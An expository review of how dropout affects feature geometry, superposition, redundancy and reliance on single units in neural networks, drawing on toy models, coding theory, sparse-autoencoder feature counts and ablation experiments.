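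Inputs with two features may explain the avoidance. Suppose all biases are again zero and two features from different pairs are present, with values 1 and ½. The layouts have equal errors when dropout removes both units or neither, so any difference between them comes from the cases where one unit remains.

In the aligned layout, losing the stronger feature gives an error of 1 and losing the weaker one gives an error of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. In the rotated layout, one unit carries a signal proportional to the sum of the two values and the other carries a signal proportional to their difference. Without the difference, the model outputs 0.75 for both features, with an error of 0.125. Without the sum, the error is 0.875, for a total of 1.

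Each of these losses has probability p(1 − p), so the rotated layout saves 0.25p(1 − p). For any two values u and v, where u is the larger, the saving is p(1 − p)v(u − v). If the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, this averages to p(1 − p)/12.

At low dropout rates, this saving is roughly proportional to p. With one feature, the aligned layout's saving with the best bias is p²/(3 + p), which shrinks much faster as p falls. Features could therefore lie along the diagonals at low rates and the axes at high rates, as in the experiment. But these are two separate cases, each with fixed lengths. A full prediction would have to average over all inputs, optimize the lengths and biases together, and account for why the change came at a rate as high as 50%.

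### Why dropout might rule out a pentagon

A similar calculation is relevant to Pona's finding that the five features never formed a pentagon. It assumes that the features are equally important and that exactly one is present, at value 1. Without dropout, a pentagon can reproduce that feature perfectly using squared lengths of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, which removes the false outputs for the two neighbouring features. Two antipodal pairs can represent only four of the five features, so their average error is 0.2.

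With dropout at 0.4, even the best pentagon has an error of about 0.46, compared with 0.52 for antipodal pairs with zero bias. When dropout turns one unit off, the activation vector lies along the other unit's axis and may point more towards a different feature than the correct one. A bias large enough to remove this false output would also remove much of the correct output.

Dropout thus reduces the pentagon's advantage from 0.2 to about 0.06 but does not eliminate it. Pona's features differed in importance, which favors antipodal pairs because they can leave out the least important feature. Inputs with several features, which cause larger errors in either arrangement, may also contribute to the pentagon's disappearance. The example makes that disappearance plausible but does not prove that antipodal pairs are the best arrangement in Pona's model.

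### Aligned units can still be polysemantic

In Pona's models with two hidden units, features lay along single units, but the units were not monosemantic. A unit aligned with an antipodal pair of features has a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for an unrelated one, so a researcher has to examine both signs to interpret the unit.

Such pairs can also form when there are enough units for every feature. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a similar autoencoder with no dropout and no bias, trained on one feature at a time. Its loss penalizes the sum of absolute activations. This penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate, while the pressure to store a feature increases large weights faster than small ones. Each feature therefore ends up on a single unit, usually the one where its weight happened to start largest.

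In a layer of m units, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. If those weights have opposite signs, both features can stay there, because the output ReLU sets the resulting negative output to zero. With 100 features and 200 units, about 25 pairs start on the same unit, and about half of these have opposite signs. The number of polysemantic units in the experiments followed this kind of estimate.

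The penalty on absolute activations aligns features for a different reason than dropout does. For a feature of strength 1, the penalty is 1 if the feature sits on a single unit and 1.41 if it is spread evenly over two, so it pushes even an isolated feature onto a single unit. Dropout favours spreading an isolated feature, so any alignment under dropout must come from the way features share the layer, including the effect of the biases and the output ReLU.

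*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) reports that noise in the activations can also produce polysemantic units, even when a network has more units than it needs to represent each feature separately. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same effect with dropout, although dropout noise depends on the size of the activation and other kinds of noise may not. One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that its features never occur together during training, so two features on the same unit never interfere. The reader predicted that polysemantic units would become much rarer if features sometimes occurred together.

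### How far the toy results carry

Both dropout experiments were reported in forum posts without formal review. They cover a few dropout rates in very small models and give little information about how much the results varied between training runs. Elhage and colleagues found models with two hidden units much harder to optimize than models with three, and got clean results only by training each model several times and keeping the one with the lowest loss. A single run that ends in antipodal pairs may therefore have missed an arrangement with lower loss. The first experiment sampled many orientations, so one bad run would affect it less, but its results could still reflect where training tends to get stuck.

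The results are also limited in scope because both experiments applied dropout masks to a linear layer that compresses existing features. Such a layer is closer to a transformer's residual stream than to the ReLU units of a feed-forward layer. Nanda distinguishes this kind of compression from computing new features with an activation function. With an activation function, the units are already privileged without dropout, and neither experiment tested what dropout adds in that case.

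Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about its geometry and how it develops during training. The same caution applies to pentagons, antipodal pairs and the 50% threshold for alignment. Pona expected dropout to have more complex effects in multi-layer transformers. A reader suggested that features might become less crowded within each layer while the model duplicated computations across layers. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives some support to the finding that dropout reduces the number of stored features, since it reports a similar reduction in small networks trained on a different task.

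## Redundancy, capacity and the number of features stored

In the toy models, dropout usually reduced the number of stored features, while in linear networks it favours spreading each feature over several units. These effects may be connected, because a layer that stores a feature in several places has less room for others. But dropout's inventors thought it worked by preventing co-adaptation, not by copying features.

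### The co-adaptation argument

Hinton and Srivastava's two papers present an argument that can be broken into five steps:

1. In ordinary training, each weight changes in whatever way reduces the error, given what all the other units are currently doing. A unit can therefore end up correcting the mistakes of particular other units.
2. A large network can fit a small training set almost perfectly in many different ways, and many of these involve complicated groups of units that have adjusted to one another.
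3. Such adjustments suit the training examples but tend to fail on new ones.
4. Dropout makes the presence of every other unit unreliable, so a unit cannot count on specific partners.
5. Each unit must therefore learn a feature that is useful alongside many different combinations of other units, and such features work better on new examples.

The weak point in the argument is between steps 4 and 5, because dropout stops a unit from relying on one particular partner but not on a group of partners that do the same job. If any one of ten units can supply a correction, then at a dropout rate of 0.5 the correction is available 99.9% of the time. A network can therefore adapt to dropout either by making its units useful on their own or by giving every unit enough substitutes.

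In two analogies used to argue for dropout, the parts become simpler and several of them serve the same purpose. Srivastava and colleagues compare ten conspiracies of five people with one conspiracy of fifty. If each person turns up half the time, all fifty turn up about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, while at least one of the small conspiracies is complete 27% of the time. Hinton and colleagues compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up large sets of genes that work only together. They suggest that a function is more robust if an organism can achieve it in several ways, each involving few genes.

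Srivastava and colleagues expect the units in a layer to keep learning different things under dropout. They consider keeping many copies of each unit a poor way to cope with dropout, just as repeating every symbol is a poor way to send a message through a noisy channel.

So the argument supports the predictions that each unit is useful without particular partners and that several units carry the same information (redundancy). A layer with one unit per feature could satisfy the first prediction without the second. The difference matters for ablation because a feature with several copies survives until the last copy is removed.

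Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders on handwritten digits, each with 256 ReLU hidden units, one with dropout at 0.5 and one without. Their test errors were similar. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while single units trained without it did not seem to detect anything meaningful. This fits the first prediction, but they judged what the units detected by looking at pictures of the weights, and did not measure how much each unit depended on the others or how many units carried the same information.

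### Shared features with separate errors

Mori and Mignacco's theory allows a more exact test. In their simplest case, the teacher network has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's incoming weights are a multiple of the teacher's weights plus an error at right angles to them. The student adds the outputs of its two units, so their errors partly cancel if they differ and reinforce each other if they are identical.

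Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and pick up nearly the same errors, whereas with dropout some examples update only one of them. If the weights start at zero, the equations for early training imply that the correlation between the two units' errors equals the keep probability θ, because each unit learns from a fraction θ of the examples, and a fraction θ of those also update the other unit. Averaging the two units reduces the variance of the error to 75% of a single unit's at θ = 0.5, but does not reduce it at θ = 1.

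Mori and Mignacco followed training for longer with noisy labels and θ = 0.68. Dropout made the errors less correlated. It also left each unit less well aligned with the teacher, because it received fewer updates, but the network as a whole was substantially more accurate.

This result combines the two predictions. Both student units redundantly learn the same feature, but their errors differ. Dropout can therefore improve a network by making the copies of a feature less alike, even though it does not stop units from learning the same one.

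If the labels have no noise, dropout helps early in training only when the learning rate exceeds 6/(4K − 1), where K is the number of student units. This threshold is 0.86 for two units and 0.15 for ten. When Mori and Mignacco chose the learning rate and the keep probability together, the best early choice was no dropout, because at that stage dropout only compensates for steps that are too large.

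Their model also uses each training example only once, so it has no fixed training set to overfit. It supports the claim that dropout makes units less dependent on the same chance effects in training, but does not test steps 2 and 3 of the original argument, which concern small training sets.

### Copies, shared loads and codes

Redundancy can take several forms, which differ in how many units they need and in what the next layer has to do. Suppose a layer has four units to carry two numbers, x and y:

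- **Exact copies.** The units carry x, x, y and y. Each number survives as long as one of its two units does.
- **A shared load.** The units carry x, y, x + y and x − y, and the next layer reads each number with a fixed weighted sum. Losing a unit makes the readings less accurate.
- **An error-correcting code.** The units again carry x, y, x + y and x − y, but the next layer adapts its calculation to the units that are left. Any two of them are enough to recover both numbers. For example, half the sum of x + y and x − y is x, and half their difference is y.

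The table gives the probability that the surviving units still determine both numbers exactly.

| | Dropout rate 0.2 | Dropout rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 92% | 56% |
| Error-correcting code | 97% | 69% |

With the same number of units, the code protects the numbers better than plain repetition, which is why engineers rarely protect messages by repeating them. But this advantage exists only if the next layer can detect which units are missing and adjust its calculation, which requires nonlinear processing. Detecting missing units is also harder in a ReLU layer, where a unit may be zero because dropout switched it off or because its feature is absent.

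With a fixed linear readout, codes lose their advantage over copies. If x and y are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the best readout of either number has a noise variance of λ/2, whether the units hold exact copies or share the load through a code. Both arrangements are equalized and reach the lowest possible dropout penalty for four units. Training with squared error and a linear readout therefore does not favor codes over copies.

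### Hidden units that misfire

About twenty years before dropout, Judd and Munro showed in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* that networks trained with faulty hidden units can learn such codes. Each input activated one of several input units, and the network had to activate the matching output unit. The hidden units had activations between −1 and 1, and during training the sign of each activation was reversed with a fixed probability.

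A misfire does more damage than dropout because a reversed activation looks like a valid one. A code's resistance to such faults depends on the distance between its patterns of +1s and −1s, meaning the number of units where two patterns differ. If every pair of patterns differs in at least five units, a decoder can correct any two misfires, or fill in any four missing values if it knows which ones are missing.

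Judd and Munro trained networks with 16 inputs and 30 hidden units at fault rates from 0 to 0.4, with 100 networks at each rate. Both the average and the smallest distance between hidden patterns grew with the fault rate. Above a rate of 0.25, the smallest distances were within the theoretical bounds for the best code of this size. Ordinary training spread the patterns out much less. In a separate test with eight inputs, networks trained with more faults performed better when units misfired after training.

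An example from the paper shows how much this protection can reduce capacity. Six units that are either on or off can form 64 patterns. If any two units may misfire at once, the layer can store only two patterns that differ enough to guarantee recovery. If the units instead form two groups of three, with at most one fault per group, the layer can store four recoverable patterns by keeping three copies of one bit in each group.

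A network trained with this restricted kind of fault found the triple copies, but it needed an extra layer of two reliable units to decode them. Exact copying can be a good solution, then, when faults follow a suitable pattern. Judd and Munro also mention setting units to zero, as dropout does, but they chose sign reversal because it matches standard coding theory more closely.

### The capacity left after dropout

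Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply similar ideas to dropout. They define the capacity C of a layer as the largest amount of information, measured in bits, that it can pass on without dropout. If a network uses all of this capacity and has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction p of what remains, where p is the dropout rate. After N dropout layers, the network has about

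C(1 − p)ᴺ

bits left. With redundancy, it can send fewer bits from the start and restore the missing parts after every mask. It can then carry about

C(1 − p)

bits through any number of layers. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a network without redundancy retains 33% of C after five dropout layers and 11% after ten, compared with 80% in both cases for a network with ideal redundancy. (Marshall and Kirchner write D for the dropout rate.)

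The formula C(1 − p) comes from the theory of erasure channels, which deliver each symbol either intact or not at all. If a unit's output is never exactly zero before dropout, a zero always means that dropout has switched the unit off. The next layer receives the unit's full output with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so the average information it receives is (1 − p) times the unit's capacity. Avoiding zero barely reduces that capacity if activations are precise. With 16 bits, for instance, it rules out one of 65,536 possible values. Dropout cannot transmit more than an erasure channel, because replacing each erased symbol with a zero turns an erasure channel into dropout.

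This proof covers a single dropout layer. To preserve C(1 − p) bits through a deep network, each layer must decode the message and encode it again before the next mask, and the theorem does not show that training can find weights that do this. Marshall and Kirchner therefore trained a very deep network with dropout to preserve information about its input. The estimated information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. The network learned some form of error correction, at least in this simple task.

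The theorem is also about bits, not features, so a layer that has lost half its capacity might store half as many features, or the same number less precisely.

An experiment by Srivastava and colleagues with handwritten digits suggests that dropout uses up capacity in practice and that extra units can make up for part of the loss. With three hidden layers of 2,048 units and a keep probability of 0.1, the test error was 2.7%. The training error was also high, so the network was too constrained to fit the data. They then widened the first two hidden layers to 2,560 units each and the third to 5,120. At the same keep probability, an average of 256 units stayed on in each of the first two layers and 512 in the third, and the test error fell to 1.7%.

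### Why redundancy might make units polysemantic

If only one unit represents each feature, dropout removes the feature completely whenever it switches off that unit. Marshall and Kirchner therefore expect dropout to discourage monosemantic codes and favour codes that spread each feature over several units, with each unit helping to represent several features. In their account, dropout also damages superposition, because a full layer has no spare capacity for error correction.

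Redundancy may lead to polysemantic units, but it doesn't have to. The layer with units x, x, y and y is redundant, yet each unit represents only one number. Mixed units become useful when a layer has too few units to copy every number. If three units carry x, y and x + y, both numbers can be recovered after the loss of any one unit, while copying both numbers takes four units. But the next layer must again adapt to the missing unit to benefit fully from the mixture.

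Marshall and Kirchner looked for evidence of redundancy in trained networks by examining the covariance matrix of each layer's activations. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each of the layer's principal directions. In a redundant layer, most of the variance lies along a few directions, so the eigenvalues fall quickly when sorted from largest to smallest. They approximated the kth eigenvalue as proportional to k^α, where a more negative α means a faster fall.

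Marshall and Kirchner trained image autoencoders based on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with different dropout rates. Higher rates generally produced steeper eigenvalue spectra. In the middle and late layers, strong dropout also produced a step in the spectrum, where a group of large eigenvalues was followed by a rapid drop. A linear error-correcting code would also produce a step, but a sharper one. Marshall and Kirchner suggest that the learned code may be partly nonlinear, but they did not identify the code.

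These spectra are good evidence that dropout concentrates activity in fewer directions, but they do not show what the units represent. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, even when it turns monosemantic units into polysemantic ones. For example, if x and y have variance 1, the four-unit layer of exact copies has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the layer with units x, y, x + y and x − y has eigenvalues 3, 3, 0 and 0. The two spectra have the same shape, although only the second layer has polysemantic units.

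A spectrum can also become steeper because the network stores fewer features. In the linear network with target strengths 3 and 1 and two hidden units, dropout at 0.5 removed the weaker feature, leaving only one eigenvalue above zero. To distinguish redundancy from a loss of features, researchers need a way to count the features.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. From an activation vector h, it computes a longer list of numbers z with a ReLU layer, then uses this list to reconstruct h as

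h' = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

where each dᵢ is a learned direction in the layer's activation space. Training minimizes

‖h − h'‖² + c Σ zᵢ

where c is a constant. The second term penalizes activity, which encourages the autoencoder to describe each activation vector with only a few directions. There are more directions than units, so the autoencoder can represent features in superposition separately. If it works as intended, each direction corresponds to one feature of the original network.

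Simply counting these directions would give the same weight to a feature that is active all the time and one that hardly ever appears. Leonard Bereska and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead calculate each feature's share fᵢ of the total activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ fᵢ log fᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and three others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units N gives a measure of superposition. A value of 2 means the layer holds twice as many effective features as it has units, and a value of 1 or less means it could in principle store its features without interference.

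Bereska and colleagues tested the measure, F, on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five units. Its values correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. But the absolute values depend on the sparse autoencoder's settings. A larger autoencoder can split one feature into several, and a stronger activity penalty can suppress real features. The researchers therefore recommend using F mainly to compare networks measured in the same way.

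### Fewer effective features with dropout

To study dropout, Bereska and colleagues used multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 data bits, divided among three tasks, and three entries that indicate which task is active. The network has to determine whether the sum of the active task's four bits is odd or even, and ignore the other eight. The networks had one hidden ReLU layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. The researchers trained five networks for each setting, and three sparse autoencoders for each setting to check that the measurements were stable.

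The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose. The fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones. Width has a similar effect in the linear theory, where the threshold below which dropout removes a feature falls as the number of hidden units grows.

Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units. This leaves room for fewer features, so the network leaves out the less essential ones. A narrow network leaves out more because it has less room to begin with.

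The networks' accuracy also fell steadily as dropout increased, which allows a simpler explanation. A network that has not learned part of the task does not need the features for that part, whether or not it stores its other features redundantly. In the toy models, Pona addressed this problem by comparing networks with equal performance, and dropout still reduced superposition. The parity experiment did not include this comparison.

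The measurement itself could also lower the feature count. A sparse autoencoder with a fixed activity penalty is more likely to miss features with weaker activations. In Srivastava and colleagues' digit autoencoders, dropout reduced the average activation of the hidden units from about 2.0 to about 0.7. If dropout also shrank activations in the parity networks, some features may still be present but too weak to detect. Repeating the measurement after scaling all activations to the same size would test this.

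### Polysemantic units with less superposition

Superposition depends on the number of features in the whole layer, while polysemanticity depends on how those features are arranged across its units. Dropout could therefore increase one while reducing the other, even though superposition makes units polysemantic, so the results of Marshall and Kirchner and of Bereska and colleagues do not necessarily conflict. The next table compares several linear layers with four units each. Different letters stand for different features, all equally active, and the sparse autoencoder is assumed to find them perfectly.

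| What the units carry | Effective features F | Superposition F/N | Polysemantic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x, x, y, y | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x, y, x + y, x − y | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| a − b, c − d, e − f, g − h | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose that training without dropout produces the layer with units a, b, c and d, and training with dropout produces the layer with units x, y, x + y and x − y. Dropout has then halved the number of features, F, made two units polysemantic, and used the freed capacity to protect the remaining features against the loss of units. If dropout instead produced the exact copies in the second row, F would fall by the same amount, but every unit would remain monosemantic.

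A fall in F therefore cannot show whether the network has redundancy or, if it does, which kind. Bereska and colleagues measured the declines in effective features and accuracy, and the greater sensitivity of narrow networks, but not how many units each feature used, how many features each unit represented, or which features the networks lost. Their claim that dropout induces polysemanticity relies on Marshall and Kirchner, whose evidence is the capacity argument and the spectra.

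Researchers could use the sparse autoencoder to test whether dropout trades capacity for redundancy. Each direction dᵢ has one entry per unit, so they could count how many units a typical feature uses and how many features use each unit. If dropout makes features occupy more units while F falls, that would support the proposed trade. If F falls but features occupy the same number of units, the networks have only learned fewer features. Because accuracy also changes, the comparison should again involve networks that perform equally well.

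The table also suggests that a fall in F does not always mean less superposition. A layer with 128 units and 40 effective features has F/N = 0.31, so it already has enough units for every feature. If dropout reduced F to 20, the ratio would fall to 0.16, but this would reduce the variety of features without relieving any crowding.

### What remains in very wide networks

Dropout has a milder effect in wide parity networks, so it may no longer matter when a layer has thousands of units. In the wide networks that Chizat and colleagues analysed, the penalty, which favours sharing features among units, has almost no influence at ordinary settings, but the random updates remain. Their theory also covers a third effect, random noise in the network's output.

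As the width n grows, the effects of dropout that remain depend on how the learning rate and the keep probability θ scale with n. On average, nθ units are active.

| As the width n grows | What remains of dropout |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and θ stay fixed | Random updates |
| Learning rate and θ shrink in proportion, but nθ keeps growing | Random updates |
| Learning rate shrinks faster than θ, and nθ keeps growing | Nothing |
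| Learning rate shrinks faster than θ, and nθ levels off | Penalty |
| Learning rate and θ both shrink in proportion to 1/n | Penalty, random updates and output noise |

Chizat and colleagues proved the results in every row except the last, which they derived informally. The first row is the usual case in practice. With 4,000 units and θ = 0.5, about 2,000 units are on at each step, and the noise that dropout adds to the output nearly averages out.

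Because the penalty is absent, the co-adaptation argument is a less convincing explanation of dropout's success in wide networks. Chizat and colleagues call this argument hypothetical, along with the idea that dropout works by averaging many thinned networks. They suggest that random updates may instead help units learn features, because individual units can take larger steps than would be safe if all of them moved together.

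Random updates might also preserve the benefit found by Mori and Mignacco. Early in training, when the network's output is close to zero, the errors of different units become less correlated because the units learn from different examples. The theory of Chizat and colleagues does not include this effect, since it uses the entire training set at every training step. The effect could still occur in wide networks that learn from a few examples at a time.

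Their analysis also keeps the task fixed while the network grows, so a wide network eventually has far more units than it needs. But a layer with thousands of units can still lack capacity if it has tens of thousands of features to represent. In such a layer, redundancy might leave less capacity for other features. The infinite-width results do not rule this out, and the parity networks, with at most 128 units and a task of only 15 inputs, are too small to settle the question.

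## Reliance on single directions and generalization

If dropout makes a network store the same information in several units, removing a few of them should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Researchers can test this without knowing what any unit represents, by ablating more and more units and recording how fast accuracy falls. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to argue that networks that depend heavily on single units generalize poorly to new examples. It also argues that dropout reduces this dependence less than one might expect.

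### Cumulative ablation curves

To draw a cumulative ablation curve, an experimenter sets the units to zero one after another in random order and records the accuracy A(f) after zeroing a fraction f of them. The curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. Single-direction reliance is how quickly the curve falls.

The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is the average of A(f) over all fractions from 0 to 1. A larger area means less reliance on single units. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 10%, the area is 0.55. If it stays at 100% until half the units are gone and then falls in a straight line to 10%, the area is 0.775.

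Reliance on single directions is different from the importance of one unit. If two units carry exact copies of a feature, each looks unimportant when removed alone. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, prefer cumulative ablation for this reason. Removing one unit from a large network often does almost nothing, while removing several together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

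Adding random noise to all units is a different test because it moves the activation vector in a random direction instead of along a unit axis. Morcos and colleagues used noise to check that their results did not depend on the unit axes. But they scaled the noise on each unit to that unit's variance, so the check still depends partly on the axes. Rotating the layer would change this noise, as it changes dropout noise. Their ablations removed only units, despite the term "single directions".

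### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues studied a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the images in some training sets. Nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label, so a network can fit the label only by memorizing the image.

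They then ablated units throughout the perceptron, and feature maps in the last three layers of the convolutional networks, using ten random orders each time. They measured accuracy on the training set, where all the networks started near 100%. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always lead to a faster loss. Noise had a similar effect in the two smaller networks.

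Their explanation, which they present as a rough intuition, is based on description length. True labels follow regularities that a network can represent compactly. Random labels have no short description, so the network has to store them case by case. A memorizing network therefore uses more of its capacity, and more directions in activation space, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something it needs.

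Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found a related difference inside a single network. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they searched step by step for units whose removal would change the network's prediction for that image while affecting its other predictions as little as possible. They had to remove an average of 5.1 units to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Differences in training settings cannot explain the gap, because both kinds of image were tested on the same network.

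Each memorized image depends on fewer units, but this is still consistent with the description-length argument if different memorized images depend on different units. The network as a whole then needs many units, and removing any one of them breaks a few memorized answers.

### Predicting test accuracy

Shuffled labels force a network to memorize, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether reliance on single directions varies among networks trained on unmodified CIFAR-10. They trained 200 networks of the same design that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalization error, but they formed separate clusters instead of a smooth line.

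They also tried 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, training two networks with each. The area and the test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914. (This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely.) To imitate a practical search, they repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area:

| The chosen combination was | By area under the curve | By chance |
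|---|---|---|
| The best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| Among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| Among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen combination's test accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the best combination available. Choosing by area therefore usually avoids bad settings but seldom finds the best one.

Ablation curves might also indicate when to stop training. In a perceptron trained on MNIST, the area under the curve began to fall when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the area and the test loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.728 during training. Some of that correlation may come from the earliest stage, when low training accuracy can lower the whole curve.

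Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, measured similar curves during grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. Their network had 256 hidden units and learned addition modulo 53. At various points in training, they froze the weights and measured test accuracy with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. After about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy was rising, but even small dropout rates reduced it. After about 1,500 epochs, dropout rates below 0.2 made little difference, and accuracy held up fairly well until the rate reached 0.5.

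This confirms that robustness grows as the network learns to generalize. It doesn't show how fragile the memorizing network was, because test accuracy in that phase was near zero at every dropout rate. Measuring that fragility requires training accuracy, which Morcos and colleagues used.

### The copying argument

Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout has a limited effect on reliance on single units. A network with enough capacity can protect memorized information from dropout by copying it to several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the network needs to withstand the dropout rate used. If an experimenter ablates a larger fraction of units than dropout removed during training, the last copies start to disappear and the network fails.

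A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a network needs ten separate pieces of information to give the memorized answer to an image, and stores k copies of each piece. Ablating a random fraction f of a large layer removes all copies of a given piece with probability fᵏ, so all ten pieces survive with probability (1 − fᵏ)¹⁰. To keep this probability at 99% or more during training, the network needs three copies of each piece at a dropout rate of 0.1 and six at a rate of 0.3.

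| Share of units ablated | Answers kept, 3 copies (dropout 0.1) | Answers kept, 6 copies (dropout 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 100% |
| 30% | 76% | 99% |
| 50% | 26% | 85% |
| 70% | 1% | 29% |

In both cases, accuracy holds steady up to the dropout rate used in training and falls steeply at some point above it. Copying also uses many units, since the ten pieces occupy 60 at a dropout rate of 0.3.

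An image with a true label may need much less protection. Any one of several pieces of the image may be enough to identify it, as with the strokes of some digits. If there are ten such pieces, a network with a single copy of each would keep 97% of its answers after losing 70% of its units. It would then be robust whatever its dropout rate.

Morcos and colleagues tested their argument on perceptrons trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true labels or completely random ones. With random labels, higher dropout rates slowed training and led to worse solutions, which suggests that dropout does discourage memorization. All the networks lost little training accuracy while the fraction of units ablated stayed below their dropout rate. The networks trained on random labels began to fail soon after the fraction passed that rate, while those trained on true labels remained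 robust for longer, and about equally at all three dropout rates.

The results fit the copying argument but are not direct evidence of copies. Morcos and colleagues did not look for units carrying the same information, and the codes or shared loads described in the previous section could also protect a network up to a certain rate. The experiment also had no network trained the same way without dropout, so it can't show how much robustness dropout added beyond the rate used in training.

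The linear theory gives a reason to expect dropout training to reduce the damage from ablating any fraction of units, not just the fraction dropped in training. Suppose an experimenter ablates a random fraction f of the last hidden layer and scales up the remaining units by 1/(1 − f), as dropout does. For a linear readout and squared error, the expected damage equals the dropout penalty at a rate of f. Changing the rate only rescales this penalty, so training that lowers it at one rate lowers the damage at every ablated fraction, without a threshold at the training rate. A classifier can still show a threshold because its accuracy changes only when a wrong class's score overtakes the right one's.

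Maini and colleagues confirmed that ordinary dropout does not always prevent memorization. With a dropout setting of 0.4, their network still fitted 99.5% of the mislabelled images. They then designed example-tied dropout, which keeps some units always on and activates each of the others only for particular training images. Because these masks are fixed, the network can keep memorized information in particular units instead of spreading it out, as random masks encourage.

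After training with the fixed masks, they removed all the units tied to particular images. Accuracy on the mislabelled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, with most of the new errors on ambiguous or unusual images.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each unit's input using its mean and variance over a batch of training examples. Morcos and colleagues found that it made convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 substantially more robust to ablation, even though it doesn't switch off any units. They compared four networks with batch normalization and four without, ablating units in ten random orders for each network. They concluded that batch normalization discourages reliance on single units in a way that dropout does not, and found that it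 also lowers class selectivity.

The contrast with dropout is weaker than it seems, because the two methods were tested in separate experiments. The dropout networks were perceptrons that classified digits, while the batch normalization networks were convolutional networks that classified photographs. The dropout experiment also used networks trained on random labels, to find the point at which they failed, whereas the batch normalization experiment used true labels.

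Amjad and colleagues compared several training methods in fully connected networks on three image datasets, training 35 to 50 networks per setting. Networks trained with both dropout and batch normalization seemed more robust to random ablation than networks trained with dropout alone or with a penalty on squared weights. On CIFAR-10, batch normalization also left more units active in the deeper layers, and these units carried more information about the class. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the combination makes deeper layers more redundant, but left a closer study to later work.

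### What a random ablation to zero can miss

Ablation to zero can exaggerate how much a network relies on a unit. A unit whose activation is 2 for every input carries no information about the input and acts only as a constant offset for the next layer. Setting it to zero may seriously harm the network's performance, while fixing it at its mean of 2 changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that zero is an arbitrary value and not inherently neutral. It lists alternatives, such as the mean, the unit's value on a different input, or the constant that harms the model's performance least.

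Ablating a unit to its mean activation can also distort the network's output. A ReLU unit might have an activation of 10 for one class in ten and zero for the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting it to 1 adds weak evidence for that class to every image of the other nine. Morcos and colleagues found that ablation to the mean did more damage than ablation to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they used zero throughout.

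Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. In their ReLU networks trained with dropout on images of digits and clothing, setting units to zero was the less harmful choice, especially in the second hidden layer. In networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, the result varied. A network trained with dropout has adapted to units being zero, so ablating units to zero may bias comparisons with other networks in its favour.

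Amjad and colleagues found that ablation generally did more harm in early layers than in deep ones, so ablation curves for only the last three layers of a convolutional network may leave out much of its reliance on single units.

Removing units in a random order can also miss a small group of important units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing ten of the units that most affected accuracy on a given kind cut that accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found the same contrast for single weights. Some disturbances of the largest 10% of weights reduced image classifiers' accuracy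 by 45% to 80%, compared with 3% to 7% for random weights.

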